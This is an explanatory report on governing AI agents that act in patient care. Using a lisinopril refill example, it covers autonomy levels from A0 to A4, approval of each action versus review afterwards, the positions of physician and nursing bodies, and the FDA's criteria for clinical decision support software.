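# Governance and clinician oversight of AI systems that act in patient care

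## What does it mean for an AI system to act in patient care?

A clinical AI agent is an AI system that carries out steps in patient care, such as placing an order, messaging a patient or renewing a prescription. Most earlier medical software gave information or a recommendation to a clinician (any licensed health professional who treats patients, such as a physician, nurse or pharmacist), who then decided whether to act on it. Such software is usually called clinical decision support. The governance of clinical AI agents covers who must approve what the system does, who monitors it afterwards, and who is accountable when a patient is harmed. Medicine already settles these questions for people through licences, signatures and supervision, and much of the argument about AI is over how far the same arrangements can apply to it.

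*Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), written for an association of companies that make electronic health records, describes an agent as software that plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task, hands it to a person or stops. A chatbot, by contrast, stops once it has produced a reply. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gives the example of an agent that optimises a patient's blood-thinning treatment. It can look up guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a schedule of tests. In Dinc and Ardic's usage, though, an agent still needs a clinician's explicit approval for high-impact decisions. A buyer who sees the word "agent" on a product can therefore infer something about how the software works, but very little about what it may do by itself.

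### One refill request

Suppose a patient is running low on lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, and the pharmacy sends the clinic a renewal request. In AHRQ's *Scenario*, a table of steps from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the clinic's electronic prescribing system receives the request, matches it to a patient and adds it to a task list before anyone has looked at it. A staff member authorized to handle renewals then checks it against the clinic's protocol, the written conditions for renewing without a physician's review. If the request meets them, the staff member approves it, and the system saves a record and sends the prescription to the pharmacy. If not, a physician or nurse practitioner reviews the last visit, the laboratory results and the current medications, and then approves the request, declines it or changes the drug.

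*Leveraging and Improving Refill Protocols at Your Health System* describes the protocols at Penn Medicine, a large academic health system in the United States that processes about 11 million refills a year. Each protocol is a set of yes-or-no conditions that must all be true. Some concern time, such as whether the patient has had a recent visit or is up to date on blood tests. Others concern measurements, which vary by drug. Among blood pressure drugs, for example, those like lisinopril can push potassium too high, while beta-blockers can slow the heart. The electronic health record, the software that holds a clinic's charts, orders and messages, checks the conditions and shows each one in green or red. Of all requests, 58% had a protocol and passed it, 24% had one and failed it, and 18% had none.

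At Penn, a nurse may approve a request that passes, with the prescriber's cosignature. If the only problem is an overdue test or visit, a nurse or medical assistant can "pend" the missing order, which means preparing it for someone else to sign. Abnormal results go straight to the prescriber.

The authority to sign a prescription comes from a licence. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only if a practitioner licensed by law to administer it has prescribed it, and may refill it only if the prescriber has authorised the refill. State law determines what each profession's licence covers, and the Penn paper lists nurses' scope of practice, which varies by state, as a possible obstacle to its workflow. The nurse who approves the lisinopril works under someone else's authority to prescribe,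 within limits set in advance by a committee of physicians, a nurse practitioner, a pharmacist and others.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes orders in *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2018) as a clinician's "authorizations for tests, plans of care, and procedures" and says they belong to the medical record. CMS's more detailed guidance for hospitals, *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009), requires each entry's author to take a specific action to verify that he or she is responsible for the entry and that it is accurate. A practitioner may not sign an entry that he or she cannot review or let someone else use his or her signing code, and letting a deadline pass without objecting does not count as approval. These guidelines are from 2009 and cover hospital records, so they don't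 bind a clinic renewing lisinopril. They do explain the idea behind a signature, which is that a particular person looked at a particular entry and took responsibility for it.

Medicine has long made exceptions to that idea for routine work. The Code of Federal Regulations allows hospitals to use standing orders and protocols as long as these follow evidence-based guidelines, the medical staff and the nursing and pharmacy leadership review them regularly, and a practitioner promptly authenticates the orders in the patient's record. Staff instructions for refill software at one American health system, Northern Light Health's *HealthFinch* (2022), go beyond a pended order. The staff member names the ordering physician, picks the option "Patient Care Protocol, Cosign Required" and signs, and the refill goes to the pharmacy, evidently before the physician cosigns. A person has still looked at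 the request, under instructions to use judgement in accepting it or proposing something else.

### Where software can enter

Software can take over part of this sequence at four points. It can find information, such as the last potassium result, the blood pressure readings and the date of the last visit. It can recommend an action, such as renewing the drug for 90 days or repeating the blood test first. It can prepare the order, filling in the drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy, and leave it for a signature. It can also send the order.

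Preparing something and sending it may be only a click apart, but everything that CMS attaches to a signature depends on that click. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of the field, also treats drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency, and would limit what a system may execute according to how reversible and consequential the action is. When a system submits something by itself, any error leaves the clinic before anyone there has seen it, as *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, points out about requests to insurers. In the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses drew a similar distinction between consulting a tool and delegating parts of a workflow to it, although the interviewers' briefing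 had not introduced it.

### A scale from A0 to A4

In November 2026 the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published a scale that turns these entry points into five levels of autonomy. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, call the lowest level informational support (A0) and the next one advisory decision support (A1). Above these come human-confirmed execution (A2), then bounded delegated action (A3), and at the top adaptive autonomous management (A4). Applied to the blood pressure patient, the five levels look roughly like this:

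| Level | What the system may do | The blood pressure patient |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Supply information | It shows the latest potassium result and blood pressure readings |
| A1 | Recommend | It advises renewal; a clinician writes the order |
| A2 | Prepare an action that a clinician must authorise in that case | It fills in the prescription; a clinician checks it and signs |
| A3 | Act within set limits, with no approval of the particular case | It sends renewals that pass the protocol and refers the rest to a clinician |
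| A4 | Manage care over time and adapt as it goes | It changes drug and dose over months as readings come in |

A system's level depends only on whether it has authority to execute the action and whether a human authorises that specific case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the output sways the decision, how far into the future the system's actions reach, and how far its scope can change, but these don't affect the level. A recommendation that nearly every clinician follows therefore stays at A1, even if in practice the software is making the decision. That seems an acceptable limitation for a scale that people can apply by looking at permissions, but it means that a system at a low level may still strongly influence decisions.

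Levels apply to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. A single record system might work at four levels at once by summarising charts, suggesting doses, preparing blood test orders for signature and sending appointment reminders. The same refill check is advice when a nurse reads the result and writes the order, but delegated action when the prescription goes out without anyone reading the result. The level of a single task can also vary between patients. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose systems that act alone on some patients' cases and only support the clinician on others. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, also divide workflows into tasks. They would let software schedule follow-up visits under fixed rules but leave chemotherapy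 doses entirely to physicians, and they would tighten control over any task when the patient is unstable or the data incomplete.

The drawback is that hospitals buy whole products, and listing every task and action inside each one will take a lot of paperwork. Liu and Liu want independent studies of this burden and of whether different people using the scale would assign the same level. Legislators may prefer a coarser classification. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that Utah's draft law of November 2026 has only three classes: assistive, directive and integrated autonomous.

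Two boundaries on the scale matter more than the others. One is between A1 and A2. At A1, the clinician still has to turn the advice into a drug, a dose and a quantity, and may notice a problem while doing so. At A2, the system has already written the order, and the clinician only has to check and release it. Liu and Liu therefore require an authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. A strict reading would rule out both approving forty refills with one click and sending an order automatically unless someone objects within the hour.

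When a system moves from A2 to A3, a person no longer approves each case. Human judgement instead goes into setting the rule for which drugs, patients and potassium values the system may handle alone. A mistake in that rule affects every patient who fits it, and the clinic finds out afterwards. The paper's proposed controls, such as a written record of what a system may do and under what conditions, are mostly a response to this change. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* numbers its levels differently but also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition.

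People disagree over whether health care should move up the scale. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), which has its own four levels of AI autonomy, says that getting the full value of AI requires progress toward the upper two, supervised and full autonomy. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and think that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. The answer depends on how well clinicians check what software prepares and how well the software performs without them, which no classification can determine.

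### Four systems on the scale

A tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note is at A0 if it only organises what the patient and clinician said. Pan, Liu and Liu class note drafting as a low-risk assistive task because a clinician can readily verify the text and the draft does not directly affect the patient. The draft could also be considered an action awaiting confirmation, and so A2, because a signed note is an official record entry. That argument has some force in billing and in court, but less in bedside care. The level certainly changes when the tool adds a suggested diagnosis (A1) or queues a blood test that the physician mentioned aloud (A2).

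A drafted reply to a patient's message is A2 because the text is ready to send and takes effect once a clinician releases it. Reply drafting is easy to mistake for note drafting because both produce prose, but replies are written for patients, and a patient who reads that a new symptom is nothing to worry about may stay at home. Pan and colleagues describe drafts that are too reassuring or that miss signs calling for urgent care. A system that sends routine replies itself is A3.

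An automatic refill is A3 when the software checks the protocol and sends the prescription without anyone approving that patient's case. It stays at A3 because the software works within fixed limits. For example, it may renew lisinopril at the existing dose, but it may not change the dose or proceed when the potassium result is missing.

The insulin case is harder. To be A4, a system must have both room to adapt the course of treatment and the authority to carry it out. One that adjusts a patient's doses over several weeks, revising its plan as the blood sugar responds and without asking, seems to meet that test. Working over a long period is not enough on its own. Dinc and Ardic sketch an agent that follows a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that needs regular blood tests. It watches results for months, looks for trends and raises alerts, but a human must consent before any change of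 dose. That agent is A1, or A2 if it prepares the new order. An insulin system that asks for approval of every change would sit at the same levels. One that changes the dose itself within a narrow range, by a rule that the clinician fixed at the start, fits better at A3.

### In the loop and on the loop

Policies on medical AI often promise a "human in the loop". Strictly, the phrase means that a clinician approves each action before it takes effect, as A2 requires. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts within limits while a clinician monitors it and reviews its actions afterwards. A3 and A4 offer at most this second kind of oversight. The distinction hardly applies at A0 and A1, because the clinician acts rather than the system.

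*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* would require approval of each action when a system places an order or updates a medication list. It accepts review after the fact only when actions are easy to reverse and too numerous to approve one at a time, and when alarms are good enough to flag an unusual action before it does harm. Refills are easily numerous enough. Whether they are easy to reverse is less clear, because a clinic can cancel a prescription until the patient collects it but cannot undo the effects of a month of tablets taken while the patient's potassium was rising.

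People use the terms loosely. The same guide defines "in the loop" as approval of each action, but one of its diagrams applies the term to an inbox tool that staff check only periodically. It also notes that someone who clicks "approve" in under five seconds is technically in the loop. A promise of human involvement therefore means little unless we know which action the human approves and when.

It also matters which human stays involved. Under the Northern Light procedure, a staff member looks at the request and signs it, and the physician cosigns. If software replaced the staff member and the physician still cosigned afterwards, the clinic could truthfully say that the physician's role had not changed. But no one would look at the request before the drug went out.

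### What physicians use now

The figure most often cited for AI adoption comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US physicians. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices". The underlying survey, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the 81% "any awareness or use". AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026, and 1,342 of them answered this question. The 81% combines 72% who had taken up at least one of 17 listed uses and 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offered. It is odd to count the second group as users. Without them, the share rose from 38% in 2023 to 72%, slightly less than the claimed doubling, and the list of uses grew between the two surveys.

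Most of the uses these physicians reported are low on the scale. The most common was summarizing research and standards of care (39%), followed by preparing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), preparing billing codes and visit notes (28%), and summarizing charts (28%). Drafting replies to patients, the clearest A2 use among the common ones, rose from 9% in 2024 to 19%, and 17% of physicians reported using AI to help with diagnosis. None of the seven most common uses requires a system to act without approval, though the AMA did not ask about approval and relied on physicians' own reports.

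Other sources from 2026 are consistent with this. PHTI found in February that most commercial products were still at its two lowest levels of AI autonomy, and *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, from June, describes current agentic systems as substantially human-supervised. However, *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* mentions inbox tools that in some configurations send replies to patients, and agents that submit requests to insurers without anyone triggering them. A survey of physicians is a poor way to count such systems, because physicians may never see software that works in the background.

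## What do medical and nursing bodies say should apply?

Medical and nursing associations cannot fine a hospital or take a product off the market, but legislators borrow from their statements, hospitals copy them into their own policies, and a court may consult them when deciding what a competent clinician would have done. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that industry groups have been writing guidance on AI agents in the absence of federal regulation. The framework Vaidya describes, which the AMA published in October 2026, deals more directly with software that acts than the older statements do.

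### Authority that an agent has to earn

The AMA holds that an AI agent may perform clinical functions only if evidence supports it and its performance stays high. To guide liability and licensure, the AMA then asks four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). Vaidya says these questions are needed because an agent can finish several steps with nobody watching, so an inaccurate or biased decision may hurt a patient before a clinician can step in.

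These recommendations are easier to agree with than to apply to, for example, an agent that renews lisinopril, the blood pressure drug from the refill example, without a clinician approving each request.

"Handling refills" is too broad a description of the agent's task. It covers renewing the same dose when the patient meets every condition of the protocol, ordering an overdue potassium test, and raising the dose, which are separate tasks. Evidence that the agent renews prescriptions well gives a clinic little information about how well it raises doses. A clinic that takes the AMA's question seriously would have to grant permission task by task, much as Liu and Liu assign autonomy levels.

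The situation matters because the same renewal can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, and a woman who has become pregnant since her last visit may still pass every check in the protocol because nobody has entered the pregnancy in her chart. A nurse who knows her might catch this, but an agent that reads only the chart cannot. The clinic could exclude patients who might become pregnant, or have the agent ask them before it renews. Staffing matters too, because an agent that refers doubtful requests to a clinician is less safe on a holiday weekend, when no clinician is reading the referrals.

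Accountability is harder to assign. If an agent sends two hundred prescription renewals overnight, the prescriber's name is on all of them, even though the prescriber has read none. Responsibility could also lie with the committee that wrote the protocol, the clinic that switched the agent on, or the developer. On October 29, the AMA released a separate framework on how these parties should share responsibility. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes it as a more detailed breakdown of the AMA's earlier guidance.

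A study that follows patients and looks for high potassium, fainting or hospital visits would be better evidence than a count of how often the agent agrees with staff. An agent that renews exactly the requests that pass the protocol will agree with the protocol perfectly, even if the protocol is wrong. The study would also have to be large. If a hypothetical one in 10,000 unsupervised renewals caused serious harm, a trial of 1,000 renewals would find no harm about nine times out of ten. At Penn Medicine, where more than six million refill requests a year pass a protocol, the same hypothetical rate would mean more than 600 harmed patients a year. A pilot that finds no harm is therefore weak evidence of safety for a task performed millions of times.

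The AMA's principle also doesn't specify whom the agent must outperform. The comparison could be with a careful physician who has time to read the chart or with the hurried staff member who now clears the queue, and an agent might pass one test but not the other.

The requirement that performance stay high means that an agent can lose authority as well as gain it. Liu and Liu propose an "autonomy safety case", a document that ties what a system may do to evidence from that particular deployment and to the risks that remain. When the conditions behind the permission fail, the clinic withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. If the feed of laboratory results breaks, for example, the refill agent would drop from A3 to A2 and prepare prescriptions for signature until someone repairs the feed. The AMA's principle needs some mechanism of this sort because a hospital that grants authority based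 on an earlier study otherwise has no particular reason to reassess it.

### The AMA's other policies of 2026

Four months earlier, in June, the AMA had taken what looks like a firmer line. Its House of Delegates, which sets its policy, agreed that AI should serve as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", in the words of the AMA's press release. One resolution, quoted at length by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), instructs the AMA's leaders to press for laws requiring AI tools to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". The tools would also need transparent, auditable data on safety and efficacy, and would be subject to rules on liability and documentation.

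"Direction" could mean that a physician signs each prescription, or that a physician approves a protocol and lets a nurse apply it, as clinics already do for refills. If the looser sense counts, the resolution would permit an agent at A3 as long as the treating physician had set its limits. The phrase "not an autonomous decision-maker" suggests otherwise, although one could argue that software following a fixed protocol makes no decision of its own. I suspect that many delegates who voted for the policy would disagree about this case.

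The June policies are strictest about insurers. The AMA opposes replacing physician review with autonomous or semiautonomous AI when health plans decide what to cover. It wants plans to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a refusal. It also wants regular audits of the software, extra audits after any significant change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines, and a comprehensive review every year. Hardly any of this is specific to insurance. A refill agent also depends on a model and a guideline, and a change in how often patients need potassium tests could make renewals unsafe that were safe before.

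The AMA asks for less strict requirements for the tools that clinicians themselves use. It plans to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for validation, explainability and the attribution of evidence. According to the AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, physicians should receive information that may include the source of the data and a grade for the strength of the medical evidence. This information helps a physician who is weighing advice, but it helps a patient much less if the prescription goes out before anyone can read the grade.

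Some members wanted more, and a resolution submitted to the June meeting (AMA, 2026) called for weekly, fortnightly or monthly meetings to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations, including delayed consequences of earlier care. Looking for delayed harm makes sense for refills, because potassium can rise for weeks before anyone notices, but reviewing every patient is impractical. At Penn's volume, about 120,000 requests a week pass a protocol, so a committee could review only samples and cases flagged by an alarm. Another resolution before the AMA includes conditions on payment for AI in clinical care, among them clinical validation and compliance with state medical practice and licensure laws. Both resolutions are proposals and are not by themselves evidence of what the AMA as a whole believes.

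*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which the AMA wrote with the Digital Medicine Society and released in August, names five enduring responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. The Digital Medicine Society's agenda for an AMA event on the same subject called for licensure and governance arrangements that leave room for innovation "while preserving physician accountability and patient trust". The framework does not list tasks that software may never perform. Instead, physicians are to "help define" which work should stay under their lead, what technology can safely support, and "where human oversight remains essential". The last phrase implies that oversight is not essential everywhere,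 but the AMA gives no examples of where it is not.

The framework also asks the profession to preserve the independent expertise that oversight depends on. A physician who has never handled refills, for example, will find it hard to judge whether an agent is handling them well.

The November policy sounds the most absolute of the four. The AMA's announcement, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine, and the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI". This may change less for the refill agent than it seems to, because the nurse who approves a renewal at Penn isn't licensed as a physician either. She works under a prescriber's authority, within a protocol, and an agent could in principle do the same without a licence. The policy opposes software that holds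 a physician's authority in its own right. A human would still have to take responsibility for every prescription, but might not read each one.

The AMA has also proposed risk-based oversight of generative AI to the Food and Drug Administration and published an eight-step governance toolkit for health systems.

### Physicians, licensing boards, nurses and pharmacists

Other physician organizations share the AMA's position. On October 1, 2026, the AMA joined the American Academy of Family Physicians, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, the American College of Physicians (ACP) and the American College of Surgeons in ACP's *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). "Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's preferred expansion of AI, a term that emphasizes helping humans over replacing them.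 The signatories include the main primary care bodies, and primary care is where refill requests and patient messages accumulate.

The ACP, which represents specialists in internal medicine, had set out its position two years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024). The paper says that AI could transform the delivery of care but should not replace physicians' decision-making. It mainly concerns tools that inform a decision, so it applies readily to A0 and A1 but would have to be extended to cover software that sends a prescription.

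The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the state boards that license and discipline US physicians, so its April 2024 guidance carries more weight. Under it, a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations. A physician who follows a recommendation should be able to give a reason, and one who departs from it should document why. Following the software without a reason may fall below the standard of care even when the patient does well. These expectations work for advice and prepared orders, but they are hard to apply to an agent at A3 because no person reasoned about the particular renewal. The physician could only defend the decision to let the agent handle renewals of that kind.

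The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, centered its 2025 statement on a "physician in the loop" who keeps the authority to review and override the software's output. Of the physicians' statements, this comes closest to ruling out delegated action, at least if "in the loop" is read strictly.

In its 2022 position on the ethical use of AI, the American Nurses Association treats AI as an addition to a nurse's knowledge and skill and holds nurses accountable for their own practice when they use it. This matters for refills because a nurse often approves them. If software makes the check and the nurse only releases the result, she is still accountable but no longer exercises much of the judgment that justified holding her accountable.

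In a 2020 statement, the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists said pharmacists should take part in designing, validating and monitoring AI that affects the use of medicines. Pharmacists are the last to see a prescription before it reaches the patient, and may notice a drug interaction that the clinic's AI agent missed. But the prescription carries a physician's name, so the pharmacist may not know that no physician read it.

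### Where the statements agree and differ

The bodies agree that a physician or nurse should remain involved, but they mostly do not specify whether that clinician must approve every action. The World Medical Association's language is the strictest. The AMA's terms "direction" and "oversight" could mean either a signature on each prescription or a protocol with later review, so a hospital could adopt them in good faith and end up at either A2 or A3.

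The medical and nursing bodies differ more over responsibility. The state boards place it on the physician who uses the tool, and the nurses' association places it on the nurse for nursing decisions. The AMA wants to divide it among several parties. Both views can be right, because a licensing board and a court decide different questions. But a physician might reasonably object to answering to the board for an agent that the hospital chose and configured.

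Medical and nursing bodies' demands for evidence have become stricter as AI systems have become more capable. The ACP and the nursing bodies published their positions before AI agents were common. By October 2026, the AMA was asking for evidence as a condition of giving AI systems authority to act.

Read together, the AMA's policies seem to allow greater autonomy in a limited form, in which an agent may take on clinical functions if the evidence supports it, under a physician's direction and without a licence of its own. The June language about assistive tools is hard to reconcile with this unless "decision-maker" means someone who exercises judgment, rather than anyone who acts. The AMA would help hospitals by saying which meaning it intends.

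### Are physicians protecting patients or their own position?

Critics object that physicians' associations represent physicians, who lose income and standing if software can do their work. The AMA has also campaigned for years against letting nurse practitioners practise without physician supervision, so its insistence on physician-led care did not begin with AI. Physician review can also delay care. Suppose the lisinopril patient is overdue for a visit and the clinic has no appointment for two months. Her request fails the protocol, and she runs out of tablets while it sits in a physician's inbox. Her alternative to the agent is a gap in treatment, and a physician's judgment, however good, doesn't help her if she can't get it.

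Objections to requiring a physician's approval have grown stronger as the software has improved. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes a growing debate over whether AI will replace doctors in clinical care. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* discusses experts who think AI could deliver better care than doctors alone or doctors using AI. If they are right, requiring a physician's approval makes care worse as well as slower.

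In a survey that EMARKETER reports, 99% of physicians said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none favoured letting AI manage routine clinical decisions without physician oversight. This is evidence of what the associations' members want, but not of whether they are right, and the critics would predict the same result. The question also covers very different decisions. Some of the same physicians might be glad to be rid of lisinopril renewals, since 92% saw AI's greatest value in reducing administrative work.

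In its August framework, the AMA states that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today" and welcomes new ways of dividing work that improve access. Its chief executive, John Whyte, argues that patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs". In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), Jolene Ackerson of the consultancy Optum Advisory says that data alone can't settle the choice between a support tool and a replacement. This view has some merit, because a patient deciding whether to accept side effects in exchange for a lower risk of stroke may want to talk to someone, and a benchmark score doesn't measure that.

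But the reply is weaker for refills than for difficult conversations. Few patients talk with a physician when they renew lisinopril, and a cosignature added afterwards does not change that. Under the August framework, physicians also have a central part in deciding which tasks they should give up, which is the arrangement the critics distrust. The October principle is a better answer to the critics, because the evidence may not support the people who asked for it. It would be a stronger answer if someone other than physicians judged the evidence and the AMA held the existing refill process to the same test.

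Companies that sell agents gain from removing the signature and physicians gain from keeping it, so self-interest is a poor guide to who is right. The access argument is strongest when the agent's mistakes are rare and easy to correct and the patient would otherwise go untreated. It is much weaker for a patient starting insulin, because a wrong dose could cause harm within hours and the clinic may have a nurse available that afternoon.

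## What does United States law require?

In the United States, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, and each state decides who may diagnose, treat and prescribe. This division is easy to apply to an infusion pump, which a company makes and a nurse operates. It is harder to apply to an AI agent that renews lisinopril prescriptions, because the agent is a product doing work for which a person would need a licence, or supervision by someone who has one. FDA clearance does not give software authority to prescribe, and a state cannot clear a device for sale, so meeting the federal requirements does not meet the state ones, or vice versa.

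### The exemption for decision support

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Read literally, that covers much of the software in a hospital. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress therefore removed several kinds of software from the definition. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list administrative support, patient records, the transfer and display of data, wellness software and some clinical decision support. The exclusion for decision support, section 520(o)(1)(E), has four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

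1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
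4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on all four criteria, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a full transcript of it. The FDA counts a single potassium result in the chart as medical information. It counts readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device. For cases in between, the agency relies on examples. It counts several troponin tests over 24 hours, used to estimate the size of a heart attack, as a pattern, but not a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry panel.

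The third criterion limits the exemption to advice for professionals. Software that gives the same advice to patients or their caregivers doesn't qualify.

The fourth criterion matters most for oversight. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended patients, identify the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show the patient information relevant to the recommendation and identify any missing data. The agency gives the example of a program that ranks depression treatments by their results in past studies. It is a device because the clinician gets neither the full study reports nor an indication of which studies best match the patient.

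A refill protocol made of yes-or-no conditions can easily meet this standard. A large language model can list its inputs and cite a guideline, but its explanation may not match how it reached its answer, and a clinician has no simple way to tell.

The criterion also concerns what the developer intends and what the clinician *could* do, so exempt software does not become a device because a physician accepts every recommendation within two seconds. The FDA's assessment of the product's design takes into account how automated the software is, how urgent the decision is, and automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. Section 520(o)(1)(E) does not require anyone to check whether clinicians review the basis for recommendations once a hospital starts using the software.

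### What changed in January 2026

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2022 guidance had drawn criticism. The FDA published a new version on January 6, 2026. The four criteria are in the statute, so the agency could change only how it interprets and enforces them.

The main change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. The FDA still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning it will not enforce the device requirements. This applies, for example, to software that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026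 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this relaxation among the three main changes.

The other change concerns urgency. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the language that made software for time-critical decisions automatically fail the third criterion, but left it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. The agency reissued the guidance on January 29 with a correction deleting such language from two pages. Urgency now counts under the fourth criterion, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time for review. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can therefore benefit from enforcement discretion, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours cannot.

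Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. That fairly describes the text, but the practical effect may be larger, because busy clinicians usually want a single answer and language models readily produce one. A clinician at least has to choose from a list, but can only accept or reject a single recommendation. The FDA has thus relaxed enforcement for the format in which automation bias seems most likely to matter. The software is still legally a device, however, and the agency could resume enforcement without asking Congress.

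### A refill agent and a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and many hospitals run software that scans charts for early signs of it. The table compares a sepsis alert of this kind with two versions of the refill agent, one that recommends renewal to a clinician (A1) and one that sends the prescription on its own (A3).

| Criterion | Refill agent, A1 | Refill agent, A3 | Sepsis alert |
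|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met, if it reads single laboratory results and blood pressures from visits | Met, on the same condition | Depends on the data; hourly monitor readings fail |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Met | Doubtful, because it also sends an order | Met, if the data pass criterion 1 |
| 3. Supports or makes recommendations to a professional | Met if it offers options; enforcement discretion if only renewal is appropriate | Failed, because no professional receives a recommendation | Failed, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
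| 4. Professional can review the basis | Met, if it shows the protocol and the patient's values | Failed, because the prescription goes out first | Failed, because the decision is urgent |

The FDA lists the sepsis alert as an example of a device. Enforcement discretion does not cover it because it fails the fourth criterion as well as the third.

An agent at A2, which fills in the prescription for a clinician to sign, is harder to classify. The FDA's closest example is probably software that drafts a treatment plan for patients with cognitive impairment, which a professional should review, revise and finalise. The agency treats that software as a candidate for enforcement discretion, and a prepared refill seems no riskier than a drafted treatment plan.

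At A3 the agent loses the exemption for decision support, but it is a device only if it also meets the general definition, and its developer could claim another exclusion. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, software intended for the administrative support of a health care facility is not a device. Sending a request to the right inbox is plausibly administrative, but deciding that a patient's potassium is low enough for another 90 days of lisinopril looks much more like treatment, even if a committee wrote the rule in advance. A developer might reply that the committee made the treatment decision and the software only applies it. The FDA's guidance contains no example of software that renews a prescription by itself, so it remains unclear whether the exclusion would apply.

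Whether software counts as a device doesn't track how autonomous it is. A sepsis alert is clearly a device even though it leaves every action to a clinician, while the status of the refill agent, which acts alone, is uncertain. Congress wrote the exemption for software that advises, so its criteria concern the advice's inputs, audience and urgency rather than how much the software does without permission.

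### The FDA on generative and agentic systems

The FDA has no separate rules for generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, or for agents. In a summary prepared for discussion in 2024, FDA staff acknowledged open questions about how to regulate generative products. On August 18, 2026, the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), and asked for comments by October 19. According to the agency's page, the paper is not guidance, changes no policy, and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

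The paper's central idea is to assess risk along two axes, what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: non-directive, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The first two correspond roughly to A0 and A1. "Supervision" might mean that a clinician signs each prescription (A2) or reviews a sample every week (A3), and much depends on which meaning the FDA chooses. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (Hall Render, 2026) notes that the agency also regards directiveness as a continuum. Directiveness does not affect a system's level on Liu and Liu's scale.

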